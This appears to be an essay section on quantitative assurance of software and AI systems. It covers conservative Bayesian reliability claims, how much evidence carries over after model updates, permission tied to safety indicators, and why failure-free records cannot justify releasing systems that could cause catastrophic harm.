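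*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a design goal. They then use whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

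Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. They ask how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than that. The worst prior assigns the other 10% to cars that are only just too dangerous, since these are the hardest to distinguish from safe ones. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, so after n miles:

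9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 19

n ≈ 69 million

An assessor with only 10% confidence at the start would need 476 million miles. The usual calculation, which has no prior, gives 275 million.

The 90% initial confidence therefore replaces about 200 million miles of driving, and it needs its own evidence. That evidence might come from a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The conservative method also cannot support a claim stronger than the design goal. After one death, it requires 3.88 billion miles, starting from 90% confidence, to show a fatality rate below 4.12 per billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. These calculations assume that miles are independent, although *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to cases where that assumption may be wrong.

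### How much evidence survives an update?

If a team retrains the model behind an agent that has handled a million requests without a serious failure, that record may not justify calling the new version proven in use. A good record may not carry over even when the software stays the same. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the software failed less than 40 seconds into its first flight.

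The team could instead discard the evidence. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, 2021). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that every software version of a self-driving car needs some road testing. But a team that updates its agent every week would never build up much evidence, and most small changes do not make a system drastically worse.

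The team's remaining option is to keep part of the evidence, depending on how confident it is that version 2 is no worse than version 1. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formulas to the million requests. The team wants 95% confidence that version 2 fails less than once in a million requests. Before release, the team was 90% confident that version 1 met a goal of one failure in 100 million requests.

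| What the team can defend about version 2 | Failure-free requests still needed |
|---|---|
| It is certainly no worse than version 1 | 0 |
| It is 99% likely to be no worse | 9,000 |
| It is 95% likely to be no worse | 680,000 |
| It is 90% likely to be no worse | 1.2 million |
| It is 80% likely to be no worse | 1.9 million |
| It is 90% likely to meet the design goal; ignore version 1 | 755,000 |
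| Nothing; ignore version 1 | 3 million |

If the team is 99% confident that version 2 is no worse than version 1, nearly all the old evidence counts. At 90% confidence, the team needs more requests than if it ignored version 1 and could defend the design goal for version 2 directly. This is because a direct claim about version 2 is stronger than a claim that it is probably no worse than version 1. In Zhao and colleagues' driving example, after 69 million good miles in the old version, the new version needs another 19 million at 99% confidence and about 170 million at 80%.

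Beyond a certain point, a longer record for version 1 increases the testing that version 2 needs. An extremely good record suggests that version 1 may have been exceptional, in which case version 2 could be much worse.

An assessor who has some direct confidence in a system under new conditions can combine it with confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. If the assessor is 80% confident that the car meets its goal in each season and 90% confident that summer is no worse, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The calculation covers a change in conditions, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

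A team needs grounds for confidence that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. Salako and colleagues list several, including a repaired defect and an added safety monitor. A monitor gives a strong argument if it can only prevent failures, because then every failure of the new version would also have been a failure of the old one. A repair gives a weaker argument because repairs sometimes introduce new faults, and the team can estimate its doubt from how often past repairs did so. Retraining gives a still weaker argument because a retrained model can fail in cases where the old one succeeded (negative flips), so the team has to test whether the overall failure rate has risen.

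Even when an update is certain to be an improvement, a team can become too confident in the new version's reliability after testing it. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old version's probabilities as the prior for the new one gives optimistic results. Suppose version 1 either never fails or always fails, so a single success would prove that it never fails. If the update changes "always fails" to "fails once in 100 uses", version 2 is better, but a single success is now only weak evidence that it never fails.

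### Tying permission to evidence

Some arrangements let a system stay in service only while the evidence supports doing so. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to claims in the safety case. Each has a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators count harm or failures, such as accidents, while leading indicators track earlier warning signs, such as a rise in uncertain classifications.

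*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a robot may take unsafe actions in at most 1% of episodes. A later check finds unsafe actions in 10 of 2,000 episodes. The observed rate is 0.5% and the upper bound on the true rate is 0.85%, so the robot passes. Thirteen such episodes would have pushed the bound above 1% and sent the robot back through the release procedure. Passing does not show how long the robot will stay within the limit.

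The FDA can authorise some updates to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how they will be tested and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on data from recent adult patients, but not extending the model to children. The plan's value depends on its tests, because a retrained model could pass them while getting worse in a way they do not measure.

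Without such a plan, a significant change may require a new application. Under one common route, the manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues point out that regulators use ideas like this without a formal account of how much confidence they justify.

A dynamic safety case would update the argument that an AI model is safe as the model, its use or the evidence changes. DeepMind's safety case shows why such updates matter. It relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers want to improve, but an external review found that it did not justify how long it would remain valid. The reviewers wanted it to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

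In a proposal by Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, each piece of evidence has a record of the exact configuration tested, a review date and the components it depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed component:

| Size of the change | Evidence relies on the component heavily | Evidence relies on it somewhat | Evidence barely relies on it |
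|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor change | The team repeats the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major change | The evidence no longer counts | The team repeats the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds |

A major model update would invalidate the shop's tests of its agent's behaviour, but the unit tests of the payment check could remain valid. The person responsible would have to review the permission if any evidence it depends on became invalid. This approach is more practical than repeating every test, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's instructions might have counted as a small patch, yet it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The proposal also has no rule for small changes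 that add up.

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes formal states that determine whether a system can stay in service, needs reassessment or requires a decision from someone more senior. These states are meant to ensure that monitoring results lead to a decision instead of just appearing on a dashboard.

These arrangements are at different stages. UL 4600 is a published standard, and the FDA has authorised devices with change control plans. Herd and colleagues have tested automatic updates to a safety case only in simulation, on a traffic cone detector. Their method is cautious and deliberately departs from Bayesian updating by cutting confidence immediately after a violation. Alsayed evaluated his framework on facial recognition, while Srivastava used an invented refund agent and says that nobody has validated the proposal empirically. Dynamic safety cases for the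 most advanced models are still mainly a proposal.

### When the first failure would be catastrophic

Monitoring usually finds harm after it has happened. If a system's first failure could kill thousands of people, withdrawing permission afterwards is too late.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show why early use is risky even with a strong safety claim. The chance of failure at the next use is at most:

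(chance the claim is right × claimed failure rate) + (chance it is wrong × worst plausible failure rate)

Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but think it could fail as often as once in 1,000 if they are wrong. The upper bound on the probability of failure in any one use is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming one failure in a trillion with the same confidence would hardly lower it.

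A common reply is to limit exposure by starting with a few uses and expanding if nothing goes wrong. In this example, the first 100 uses carry up to about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. But if a bad system fails once in 1,000 uses, 100 successes lower the engineers' estimate of the chance that the system is bad only from 1% to 0.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 2,300 successes, and a bad system would have a 90% chance of failing before then. Engineers can learn from a run without failures only to the extent that a bad system would have been likely to fail during it.

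Limiting a system's exposure makes more sense when each failure does limited damage. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far an accident-free record can justify continued use. If we start out about 92% confident that a vehicle's design has no dangerous faults, and a fleet of constant size then runs for a year without an accident, we can be 95% confident that it will run for another five years without one. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, the same confidence covers only about another year and a half, because more vehicles are on the road. To be 95% confident about 100 times as much driving as the fleet has already done, we would need to start out about 95% confident in the design, so the accident-free record would add almost nothing.

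The method also needs more initial confidence than a learned system is likely to justify. Its designers do not expect there to be much confidence that self-driving cars sold to the public will be free of dangerous faults, though they suggest an approximation for a short trial. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) goes further, arguing that accident-free testing and phased updates both expose other road users to undue risk when they are relied on for assurance. It proposes basing expansion on the safety case, which is a better approach because the absence of an accident so far may just be luck.

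Precursor events can provide information before anyone is harmed. If the shop's payment check blocks every overpayment, the shop can count the agent's attempts without losing money. This works only if the check is reliable and serious failures begin with attempts it can detect. A fall in precursors may be misleading. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Drivers may take over less often because the car has improved, or because they have stopped paying attention. Some failures, such as the loss of Ariane 5 on its first flight, give no useful warning.

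Another reply is to restrict a system to actions that someone can undo. Srivastava divides an agent's actions into those with no external effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and irreversible ones. The deployer chooses a class, and a human must approve each action in that class or a less reversible one. Approval counts as a safeguard only if the reviewers catch planted errors under a realistic workload and can block the action.

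Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. A bank can cancel a pending payment, but it may never recover the money once a fraudster has withdrawn it. CrowdStrike could replace its faulty update, but the outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If a system could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, its operating record cannot justify the first release. That justification has to come from safeguards that engineers can verify beforehand.
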